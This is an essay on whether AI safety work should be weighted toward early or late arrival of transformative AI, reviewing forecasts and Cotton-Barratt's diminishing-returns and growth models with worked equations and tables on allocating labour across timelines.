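# Whether AI safety work should be weighted toward early or late arrival of transformative AI

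## The question and what an answer requires

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation. Examples would be a system that doubled the rate of scientific progress, or one that could take control of the future from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. The literature calls that outcome AI takeover. People who work on AI safety try to prevent takeover and other harms from advanced AI through technical research on how to train and oversee AI systems, or through company policy, law and diplomacy. They don't know whether transformative AI will arrive within a few years or only after decades, and work that helps in one case may do little in the other. Because people and money are scarce, somebody has to decide how to divide them between the two cases.

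### What transformative AI is, and why nobody can date it

Karnofsky gave an early definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He described it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This comparison is hard to apply. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes part of the difficulty to Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, because it is far from obvious what it would mean for such an advance to match the industrial revolution.

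In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts AI as transformative at about the point where it could take over if misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because many plans need to produce results before then, and the upheaval would probably disrupt plans that mature later. A reader objected that these milestones differ from one another, and that people will argue for years about whether AI has passed any of them. Ord conceded that the threshold is vague. But a precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would require planners to also forecast how that date relates to the deadline for solving alignment. It would also make the answer depend on the hardest 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons.

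Ord seems to be right for someone choosing a project, since that person needs a deadline. But Ord's approach makes forecasts hard to compare. Several forecasters use a different milestone, the full automation of AI R&D, when AI systems do all the work of developing better AI systems. That could happen before transformative AI arrives and start takeoff, the period (fast or slow) in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

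The evidence does not settle when transformative AI will arrive. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and many are themselves unsure across a wide span of years. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. A "timeline" in this literature is a probability distribution like Ord's, though people often quote a single year from it. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI arrives, when only blunt responses will be possible, so waiting will not help much.

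### How long different work takes to pay off

The date matters because some projects produce results in months and others take decades. An employee of a leading AI company can change how the company tests a model, or who gets access to it, within months. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) therefore lists internal policy and governance work at AI developers among the strategies that can matter even if very little time is left. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques also look best when time is short, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor.

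National policy usually takes years, because someone must draft a measure, win support for it and implement it. Delaney thinks work on United States policy is worthwhile on almost any timeline, and that work on the policies of China and of middle powers gains value if AI comes later. Ord allows about five years for a book to have real influence, because the author has to plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait at least another year for it to make a difference.

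Other strategies may take a decade or more. A school pupil who becomes interested in AI safety must finish a degree, perhaps a doctorate, and then practise for some years before doing much research that others use. A candidate for a state legislature can become influential in national politics, but only by moving from that office to higher ones. MacAskill and Taylor judge student outreach and support for such candidates much more valuable if full automation of AI R&D comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes in 2027. They take the same view of building an AI safety community in China, because it will probably take a long time and because China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if AI arrives late.

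Work finished before transformative AI arrives may still be poorly suited to the conditions at that time. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect American leadership, the leading companies and the core technologies to be much the same as today. By 2035, all of these could have changed. Such changes would make a safety technique built around one company's current training method, or a good relationship with one official, less useful.

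*Enough about AI timelines* (2025) sidesteps the question by recommending work that holds up whenever transformative AI arrives, such as the campaign for a pause in AI development, whose demand does not depend on how far AI has advanced. A reply partly agrees, but argues that the mistake is planning around a median year rather than a distribution. Robust work is attractive where it exists, but it can still help far more in one scenario than in another, and it competes for money and staff with projects that would do a great deal of good in just one. People also have different options. Delaney would have staff at AI companies and people in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all agreed on the odds.

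### What work is aimed at, and when it is done

People often conflate the choice of which scenario a piece of work is meant for with the choice of when to do it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) treats the two separately. A foundation that pays for university courses in AI safety in 2026 is acting now to prepare for late arrival. If it instead invested the money and spent it on researchers in 2035, it would be preparing for the same scenario but acting later. An engineer who builds monitoring software for next year's models is preparing for early arrival and cannot postpone the work, because after a certain date early arrival has either happened or become impossible. So a person could believe that late arrival deserves more work in total and still consistently spend this year on early arrival.

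The best time for safety work also depends on the kind of work. Direct work, such as alignment research or drafting a regulation, tackles the safety problem itself. Field-building produces more work later by training researchers or founding organisations. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that direct work suffers more from nearsightedness, his term for how work done long before its use loses some of its usefulness because people understand the future problem poorly. A researcher might spend ten years on one part of AI safety and then learn that another part mattered more, or that mainstream AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Trained people and money avoid much of this loss because they can move to whatever turns out to be important. Serial work, whose steps must follow one another, may still have to begin early because a large staff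 hired late cannot finish it much sooner.

All of this applies to other risks too. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview, uses climate change as an example. Large harms within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects, while later harms would probably come from accumulated emissions. The two call for different preparations, and the overview concludes that a balanced portfolio has to cover several time-frames.

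### The basic equation

To compare work aimed at different scenarios one needs three quantities for each: how probable the scenario is, how much the work changes the chance of success there, and how much success is worth there. The value of the work is their product. With E for early arrival and L for late arrival:

V(E) = p(E) × c(E) × w(E)

V(L) = p(L) × c(L) × w(L)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, c is the change that one more unit of work, such as a year of one researcher's time, makes to the chance of success if the scenario happens, and w is the worth of success if it happens. V is the marginal value of work, meaning the good done by one more unit given all the other work that will be done. That other work has a large effect on c. If work has diminishing returns, so that each unit adds less than the one before, c is larger in the more neglected scenario, where the problem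 will receive less total work before a solution is needed.

Cotton-Barratt's version has only p and a term like c. MacAskill and Taylor add the value of success, w. They call the expected effect of work in a scenario, if that scenario happens, the scenario's leverage, which is c × w in the notation above.

An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 25%, late arrival 50%, and arrival after 2050 or never 25%. A year's work by a small team would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.03 percentage points if AI came early, but by only 0.01 points if it came late, because many more people would have worked on the problem by then. Let avoiding takeover be worth 1 in both cases.

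| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Change in chance of success (c), percentage points | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worth of success (w) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the work (V) | 0.0075 | 0.005 |

Late arrival is twice as likely, yet the team does 1.5 times as much good by preparing for early arrival. If success were worth twice as much when AI comes late, perhaps because institutions have had time to prepare for what follows, V(L) would rise to 0.01 and the late scenario would become the better target. Anyone who argues from probability alone, or from neglectedness alone, leaves out a factor that could reverse the answer.

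Some work aims to make the future better if humans keep control, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of this work in a given scenario is the probability of that scenario, times the chance of avoiding AI takeover in it, times how much the work improves the outcome. Low takeover risk is therefore a reason to favour a scenario, since the improvement is more likely to matter.

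When a single choice has effects in several scenarios, one adds up the products. On the blog Multiplier in 2026, a writer who posts as tlevin applied this to a master's degree in public policy. The student gives up the years 2027 and 2028 and is then 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which the degree makes no difference. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the choice would be a tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. Next, tlevin spread the importance of AI decisions over time, with 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and the rest later. The student now loses 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking. Finally, tlevin supposed that work counts three times as much if the crucial decisions fall before 2029, which made the degree a clear mistake.

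The post says the factor of three may be quite wrong, but on these figures any factor above 1.2 favors skipping the degree. At a factor of three, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even, and tlevin assumed a gain of 40%.

Under the equation, a whole community should seldom put all its work into one scenario. As more people prepare for early arrival, c(E) falls, until the next person would do more good preparing for late arrival. The sensible division is one where another unit of work would be worth about the same spent on either scenario, so the answer depends on how people and money are already divided.

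### Who has asked, and what they meant by soon

Written discussion of this question began among a small group of people. The Global Priorities Project published Ord's essay in July 2014, and a reader commenting on a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that one person's share of all safety work would be larger if AI came in 10 years than in 50. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published Cotton-Barratt's report in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, recommended $119,670 for his further work on decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). MacAskill and Taylor, Ord, Delaney and tlevin all wrote about the question in 2026. Their views are not fully independent, because Ord commented on drafts of the 2015 report, and both Cotton-Barratt and Delaney commented on the Forethought note.

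Between 2015 and 2026, "soon" came to mean a shorter time. Cotton-Barratt counted AI as coming soon if it came within two decades, by about 2035, and later if it came in the five or so decades after that. In January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor used "short timelines" to mean full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2027, less than two years away. They called 2035 medium and 2045 long. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) described the same shift in the wider debate, where industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged on a window of three to twenty years. Many sceptics' current forecasts would therefore have counted as "soon" in 2015.

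Older arguments that use "soon" to mean twenty years may not hold if it means two years, because a generation of researchers can be trained in twenty years but not in two.

In the calculations below, early arrival means transformative AI by the end of 2030, and late arrival means 2031 to 2050. Counting from October 2026, the early period lasts a little over four years. That is enough time for companies to change their practices and for some legislation to pass, but hardly enough for a first-year undergraduate to become an experienced researcher.

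Any such line is partly arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged of his own, which he drew where he thought strategies might naturally diverge. Little separates December 2030 from January 2031, but the world could change greatly between 2032 and 2049, which fall in the same category. Moving the line changes the values in the equation but not the equation itself. With a cut-off of 2035, early arrival would be more probable, and the average effect of work aimed at it would probably be smaller, because the extra years would bring in more workers. A probability estimated for one cut-off should therefore not be multiplied by an effect estimated for another. The comparison excludes the possibility that transformative AI arrives after 2050 or never. Cotton-Barratt likewise set aside the possibility that AI would not arrive within his seventy years, because he thought present work probably matters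 less in that case.

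## Models of diminishing returns

The most common argument for preparing for early arrival is that few people will have had time to prepare for it. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and the number grows by 10% a year. They will have done about 4,600 person-years of work if transformative AI arrives after four years, and about 57,000 if it arrives after twenty. With diminishing returns, an extra person-year does more good when added to the smaller total.

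The argument from neglectedness favours weighting work toward early arrival, because less total work will have been done by then. But late arrival may be several times more probable, so the right weighting depends on how steeply returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt tried to quantify this in 2015 with two models. One counts only what a unit of work achieves directly, and with his colleagues' estimates it favours early arrival by about three to one. The other counts the further work that present work brings about, and it favours late arrival by about three to two.

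### From ignorance about difficulty to logarithmic returns

Both models use an assumption from Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). The essay treats a problem as having a fixed difficulty D, so that D units of work solve it completely and any less achieves nothing. A planner can estimate D fairly well for a familiar task, such as giving every child a laptop. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D for an economical fusion reactor or a concrete description of human values. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 100 to 1,000 units, holds more than 30% of the probability.

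The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to give every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability. Let x be the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and y the most that it could plausibly need. The chance that a total of z units is enough is then

P(z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and the slope of this curve is the value of one more unit:

dP/dz = 1 ÷ [z × ln(y/x)]

Since ln(y/x) is fixed, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/z. With ten times as much total work, an extra unit is worth a tenth as much.

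Suppose alignment might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000 and about 0.0011 when it is 10,000.

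People's real beliefs don't have such sharp edges. Cotton-Barratt expected a smooth hump, but thought the flat version would rarely be off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He also derived 1/z another way. If people know nothing about the scale of a problem except that the work so far has failed to solve it, its difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. The chance that the next unit of work succeeds is then a constant divided by z.

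The result fails outside the limits. If total work stays below x, the chance of success is zero, and one more unit of work doesn't change it. His example is a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine labour, so it can't be finished with fewer than 1,000 units. Some problems may also have no solution. He told a reader that one accounts for this by multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists.

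AI safety may also not be a single problem that people either solve or fail to solve. Better monitoring, for example, could lower the risk of takeover without removing it. Cotton-Barratt gave a different argument for a field of many separate problems. If their difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more useful to solve than the easy ones, researchers who start with the easiest get about the same benefit from each doubling of resources. Returns fall somewhat more slowly if researchers work on everything at once. In one of his examples with 100 problems, doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. He suspected this was mostly an artefact of having a fixed list of problems.

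As evidence from real fields, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar pattern, though possibly for other reasons. Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relation between the number of first-rate contributors and the total number of contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relation in young ones. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how well such a count measures progress, but AI safety was a young field in 2015, and square-root returns would change his results a good deal.

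### The direct-work model

In the 2015 report, S stands for the safety problem if roughly human-level AI comes soon, by about 2035, and L for the problem if it comes later. The direct-work model assumes that an extra unit of work now has no effect on how much work other people do. The chance that the unit solves the problem is then n/r. Here r is all the relevant work, past and future, that the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution, and n is the relevance of work done today compared with work done just before AI arrives. The factor n allows for nearsightedness. Multiplying by p, the probability of the scenario, and dividing one case by the other gives

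v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

L is in the numerator of the last term because a larger total makes each unit worth less. The ratio n/r is c in the basic equation.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The table includes h, the work done on each problem by 2015, which only the growth model uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
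|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early against late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on late against early arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Past work on late against early arrival | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, meaning that a unit of direct work is worth 3.3 times as much when aimed at early arrival as when aimed at late arrival. The researchers thought late arrival was about four and a half times as likely, but early arrival still came out ahead, mainly because they expected that problem to receive a tenth as much work.

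These estimates are guesses by a few colleagues at one institute. The eight people who estimated the probabilities had discussed them beforehand, so their answers are not independent. The other estimates were made without discussion, and those for r(L)/r(S) differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### The growth model

Safety research also attracts people and money, and they produce more research. The growth model takes this to an extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, and it grows because of the work already done. If somebody raises the total ever done on a problem by 1% today, the total will still be 1% higher at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the final total is 5,000 researcher-years or 50,000. The date of arrival therefore drops out. What remains is the size of the boost: one extra unit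 raises the total by a fraction 1/h, so

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

The two results differ by a factor of five (15 divided by 3). In the direct-work model, late arrival is at a 15-fold disadvantage before probabilities are considered, because a great deal of work is still to come (a factor of 10) and present work is less relevant to it (a factor of 1.5). In the growth model, an extra unit of work increases all future work in proportion, so future work no longer dilutes it, and nearsightedness also drops out of the formula. Only the threefold difference in past work remains to weigh against the low probability of early arrival.

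Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. Direct work surely has some effect on later work. Ord pointed out in 2014 that early research can give a subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, and that a movement would struggle to survive if its concerns stayed abstract for too long. But exponential growth until the deadline is hard to believe. Ord expected a movement to level off once it had reached the people most easily interested. A movement can also shrink suddenly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* put the growth of effective altruist funding at roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and named the FTX Foundation as one of two important funders. The foundation lost its backing when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

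The 2015 report does not calculate how much growth would reverse the direct-work result, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that work on early arrival leads to no further work, while each year of work on late arrival leads to k additional, equally useful years. The two are equal when 1 + k = 3.3, or k = 2.3. Ord thought that an hour of movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of later labour. If he was even roughly right, the best field-building far exceeds this threshold, though an ordinary research paper may not reach it.

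Each model compares early and late arrival for only one kind of work, either direct work or field-building. Many people have to choose between direct work on early arrival and field-building for late arrival. Cotton-Barratt left this comparison open, but the formulas allow it. A problem's final total includes the work already done on it, so direct work on early arrival can never be worth more than field-building for early arrival. In the growth model, field-building for early arrival is worth only 0.66 times as much as field-building for late arrival. Taken literally, the formulas therefore always favor field-building for late arrival. But the same reasoning implies that field-building is at least as good as direct work even a month before the deadline, when no recruit could learn enough to help. The growth model therefore cannot be right for short periods, and it is least reliable for early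 arrival.

### How far the answer depends on the estimates

With the other medians fixed, the direct-work model favours early arrival whenever r(L)/r(S) is above about 3. Four of the five researchers gave a higher figure. The lowest estimate, 1.4, reduces the result to 0.46, and the highest, 30, raises it to 9.9. The relevance of present work matters less, since even its lowest estimate, 0.5, leaves the result at 1.1. Combining the lowest estimates of every ratio gives 0.12, and the highest give 153. No one researcher necessarily holds either combination, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

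The growth model is less favourable to early arrival over most of its range. It gives 0.22 if people have done equal amounts of work on both problems and 2.2 if they have done ten times as much on late arrival.

If the other median estimates from 2015 still hold, the direct-work model favours early arrival when early arrival is more than a fifteenth as likely as late arrival, and the growth model does so when it is more than a third as likely. Both models would therefore favour early arrival for somebody who now thinks it half as likely as late arrival. The 2015 estimates may be out of date, however, because Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to about 2035 and the balance of past work may have changed since he asked for them. If people have now done more work on early arrival than on late arrival, the growth model shifts further towards late arrival.

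#### Averages of ratios

Since r is uncertain, one has to average over its possible values. Cotton-Barratt warned that the right quantity is the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio.

Suppose the early problem will certainly receive 100 units of work, while the late problem will receive either 200 or 5,000, with equal probability. The ratio r(L)/r(S) is then either 2 or 50, and its average is 26. The value of a unit of work, however, is proportional to 1/r, which is 0.01 for the early problem and either 0.005 or 0.0002 for the late one, an average of 0.0026. Work on the early problem is therefore only 3.8 times as effective, before allowing for probability and relevance. Averaging the ratios is misleading because nearly all the expected value of work on late arrival comes from the possibility that few other people will do it. With his medians for p and n, averaging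 the ratios gives 8.6, while the correct method of averaging 1/r gives 1.3.

The same correction affects his own result. If the five estimates of r(L)/r(S) are treated as equally likely and all the uncertainty is in the late total, the proper average is about 4.6, and the direct-work result falls from 3.3 to 1.5. If all the uncertainty is in the early total, the average is about 13 and the result rises to 4.4. Neither figure is in the report. For someone who is confident about how much work the next few years will bring but has no idea about the following decades, the result should be nearer to 1.5.

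The follow-up project supported by the Future of Life Institute aimed to combine the main parameters in a single joint probability distribution, which would deal with this problem. Its abstract describes a plan to take the probabilities from existing work, measure nearsightedness from historical predictions of how people would meet coming challenges, and ask experts for the remaining parameters.

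#### Returns that diminish more slowly

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his models' results depended heavily on the logarithm. If progress instead rises with the square root of total work, r, the value of the next unit of work is proportional to 1/√r. A tenfold difference in total work then changes that value by a factor of only about 3.2, and the direct-work result drops from 3.3 to about 1.0.

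Other curves are possible. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, citing Cotton-Barratt's work. In 2021, however, Open Philanthropy modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health, with marginal value proportional to total spending to the power of −0.375. The power is −1 for logarithmic returns and −0.5 for square-root returns. Some tasks have returns that hardly diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Some routine safety testing may be like that.

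The next table shows the direct-work result for each of these curves and each of the five estimates of r(L)/r(S), with the probability ratio held at 0.22 and the relevance ratio at 1.5. Values above 1 favour early arrival. All the figures except 3.3 are new calculations.

| Returns to work | r(L)/r(S) = 1.4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.46 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
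| Square-root | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Power of −0.375 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Proportional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Square-root returns also lower the growth model's result, from 0.66 to about 0.2, because a 1% increase is then worth more when the final total is larger, so the date of arrival matters again. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore worth much less than work aimed at late arrival in the growth model, though the two are equal in the other model.

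Logarithmic returns still seem the better assumption for the chance of preventing takeover, because we don't know how hard the problem is, and logarithmic returns follow from that ignorance. The evidence for square-root returns is a count of contributors in young fields, which Cotton-Barratt himself hesitated to treat as a measure of progress. But his 2015 case for weighting work toward early arrival needed returns that diminish almost as fast as he assumed. If returns were proportional to the work done, neglectedness would give no reason to favor early arrival.

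#### When early arrival looks nearly hopeless

Extra work is useless if the total stays below the lower limit x. Someone who expects the work done before early arrival to fall far short of what alignment requires can therefore accept every step of the neglectedness argument and still favor weighting work toward late arrival.

Modelling the difficulty of alignment as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale shows how pessimistic that person has to be. This calculation keeps the three medians of the direct-work model and assumes a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the chance of success with early arrival is 16% without the extra unit, work aimed at early arrival is worth about twice as much as work aimed at late arrival. If the chance is 2.3%, it is worth about three quarters as much. The two are equal at about 4.5%, or at about 5.5% if the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude.

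These calculations are also new, and they assume that the problem is equally hard in both scenarios. Under that assumption, the argument still holds for someone mildly pessimistic about success if transformative AI arrives early, but not for someone who thinks success would then be extremely unlikely.

### Fear of looking foolish

Cotton-Barratt also considered, without a model, whether people would naturally do too much or too little work on early arrival. People tend to like close, concrete problems, which might lead to too much. But they also hate looking silly, which might lead to too little. Suppose that in 2015 the probability of early arrival really was 1%, given what people knew. In most of the other 99% of cases, people with a better understanding would later conclude that the chance had been far smaller, perhaps effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on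 work that will very probably look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it was a good bet.

He thought that this effect was probably stronger and that early arrival therefore received too little work. He also saw a danger in making work on early arrival too prominent. If it seemed to express confidence that AI was coming soon, and AI then failed to arrive on time, it could become harder to win attention for late arrival.

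He offered no data on either tendency, and the embarrassment has surely weakened since leaders of AI companies began to predict early arrival. A student who prepares for 2045 may now find it harder to justify that choice to friends in the field than one who prepares for 2028. The argument was reasonable in 2015, but it is a poor guide to which scenario people neglect today.

### Omitted terms and later objections

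The report's appendix restores two terms that Cotton-Barratt had dropped because he expected them to be close to 1. The first accounts for how widely the difficulty of each problem might range. If it spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, an extra unit would be worth twice as much on the narrower one. The second term, in the growth model, compares how fast the two fields grow, since one may be easier to build support for. He couldn't tell which, and doubted that the difference was large. A factor of two could reverse the growth result, but the direct-work result would still favor early arrival.

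The models do not account for calendar time. They treat 10,000 researcher-years as the same amount of work whether 5,000 people do it in two years or 500 people do it in twenty. To the extent that alignment work is serial, they are therefore too favourable to early arrival. Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed in 2014, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

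The models also treat the two problems as separate, although a good method for detecting deception in AI systems might help whenever AI arrives. In 2026 a reader of *Broad timelines* argued that work on early arrival carries over fairly well to late arrival, but less well the other way around. Forethought argues that researchers who prepare for early arrival form a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

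It is easy to add this to the models. Let R be the original ratio v(S)/v(L). Let t be the usefulness of early-targeted work if AI comes late, as a fraction of what late-targeted work would achieve, and let u be the same fraction in the other direction. The new ratio is

(R + t) ÷ (1 + uR)

If t is 0.5 and u is 0.1, the growth model's 0.66 becomes 1.09 and the direct-work model's 3.3 becomes 2.9, so both favour early arrival. If work carries over equally well in both directions, each model favours the same arrival time as before. The values of t and u are invented, and the reader of *Broad timelines* gave an opinion without measurements. Cotton-Barratt's description of work on early arrival suggests some caution about a high t. He thought such work might have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that at least some cases would be solved. A solution for the wrong kind of AI may be worth little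 twenty years later.

Forethought's main objection to the neglectedness argument is that resources can grow before anyone uses them. The direct-work model compares a unit of work done now for early arrival with a unit done now for late arrival, but somebody who cares about late arrival could instead invest the money or train more people first. The note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year and describes a similar pace for another ten or twenty years as not implausible. At 10% a year, resources would increase 3.3 times in about twelve and a half years, which would cancel the direct-work model's whole advantage for early arrival. At 25%, this would take a little over five years. As the note also says, governments and other funders will probably spend more in the meantime, so the additional resources would join a more crowded field.

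## Models of timing and whether work on late arrival can wait

The simplest argument for giving early arrival most of today's effort is that people have to prepare for it now, while preparation for late arrival can wait until the 2030s. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives this as one of two reasons to concentrate on near-term risks, since other people can deal with later risks when the time comes. The argument assumes that little is lost by delaying work on late arrival, which is true of only some projects.

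### Five hundred people and two possible dates

In an example posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, 500 people work on AI safety and nobody else ever joins them. Transformative AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal probability, and a planner wants both cases to receive the same amount of work. To achieve this, all 500 must work on the 2033 case for the first decade and the 2043 case for the second, which gives each case 5,000 person-years. If they were split evenly for the first decade, the 2033 case would get 2,500 person-years and the 2043 case would get 7,500, because all 500 people would work on the later case after 2033.

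The result depends on the gap between the dates. If the later date were 2038, the planner would have 7,500 person-years in total and should give each case 3,750, which means putting 125 of the 500 people on the later date from the start.

Equal hours give equal marginal value here only because the two cases are equally likely and respond equally to work. If arrival in 2033 had a 20% probability and returns were logarithmic, the later case should receive four times as much work in total. Until 2033, 200 people would work on the earlier case and 300 on the later one, and after that everyone would work on the later case.

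### A formula for dividing present labour

A small model, which is new here and not taken from the literature, extends this reasoning to a workforce that grows. Count all the labour available before the end of 2030 as one unit, and let K be the number of units available between then and late arrival. Let q be the probability of early arrival, given that transformative AI arrives by 2050, and let x be the share of present labour that goes to early arrival. The early problem then receives x units of work. The late problem receives the remaining 1 − x now and K later. With logarithmic returns, the best x maximises

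q × ln(x) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − x + K)

At the maximum, moving a little labour from one problem to the other makes no difference:

q/x = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − x + K)

Solving for x gives

x = q(1 + K)

with a ceiling of 1, since nobody can assign more than all the labour.

Cotton-Barratt's median estimates from 2015 suggest rough values for q and K. His probability ratio of 0.22 makes q about 0.18, and K is about 9 if a late problem receives ten times as much total work as an early one. With q rounded to 0.2, the formula gives a share of 2, so everyone should work on early arrival even though late arrival is four times as likely. Even then, an extra worker would do more than twice as much good on early arrival as on late arrival. Square-root returns would lower the share working on early arrival to 59%.

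This version of the formula assumes that later workers can do anything that present workers leave undone. To relax the assumption, let s be the fraction of later labour that can replace work not begun now. The formula also treats work on early arrival as useless if AI comes late, so let t be the fraction of it that remains useful, as in the previous section. The late problem now receives 1 − x + tx + sK, and the best share is

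x = q(1 + sK) ÷ (1 − t)

again with a ceiling of 1. The table keeps q at 0.2 and K at 9.

| Later labour that can replace present work (s) | Nothing carries over (t = 0) | A quarter carries over (t = 0.25) | Half carries over (t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two people who agree about when AI will arrive could therefore recommend shares as different as 20% and 100%. If nothing carries over, all present labour should go to early arrival once s exceeds about 0.44.

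The model leaves out past work, nearsightedness, the minimum amount of work a problem may need, and any help that work on late arrival gives if AI comes early. It treats K as known and unaffected by what people do now. It also assumes that people can influence events until AI arrives, but the last real chance may come earlier, for instance if a race between companies has already settled how they will behave. The value of success is also missing, but it is easy to add by adjusting q. If success is worth twice as much when AI comes late, a q of 0.2 becomes 0.11.

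Using a single value of s also hides differences between projects. Suppose that a tenth of the progress on late arrival depends on work that must begin now, and the rest can wait. A sensible planner would do only the urgent part now, and the best share for early arrival becomes q ÷ [q + 0.1(1 − q)], or 71%. The main formula gives 100% when s is 0.9. So even someone who thinks that most work on late arrival can wait should put a fair number of people on the part that can't, if that part can be identified.

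### Work that may need an early start

Serial research is an obvious candidate for an early start. In 2014, Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey needs the one below it. He thought it plainly wrong to save all research labour for the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years ahead serial research needs to start, or whether the benefit of starting early outweighs the risk of spending those years on the wrong problem.

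Some alignment researchers expect only the last step, turning the best available idea into a tested and deployed method, to take a fixed time of about 18 months. Until that step begins, they think people should look for better ideas, whether AI is 10 years away or 100. But some ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them, so somebody still has to choose between a method that could work in three years and a theory that might need fifteen.

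Growth is the other candidate, since the people who could do the work in 2040 may not be there unless somebody recruits and trains them. Ord's essay treats this as one of several kinds of labour that benefit from an early start. Another is course-setting, his term for finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. If effective altruists were training specialists in one risk when they needed people who could work on several, the mistake would do less harm the sooner somebody noticed it. He also favoured early self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is useful for more years if a student takes it at 22 than at 45, and the same is true of gaining political influence, improving management, or making an organisation less likely to collapse.

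Ord expected money invested in the stock market to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Fundraising and recruitment can increase the supply of labour much faster, but he warned that a movement that recruits too quickly may change its core values or fall apart.

Direct research came last in his order because of nearsightedness. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He guessed that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value.

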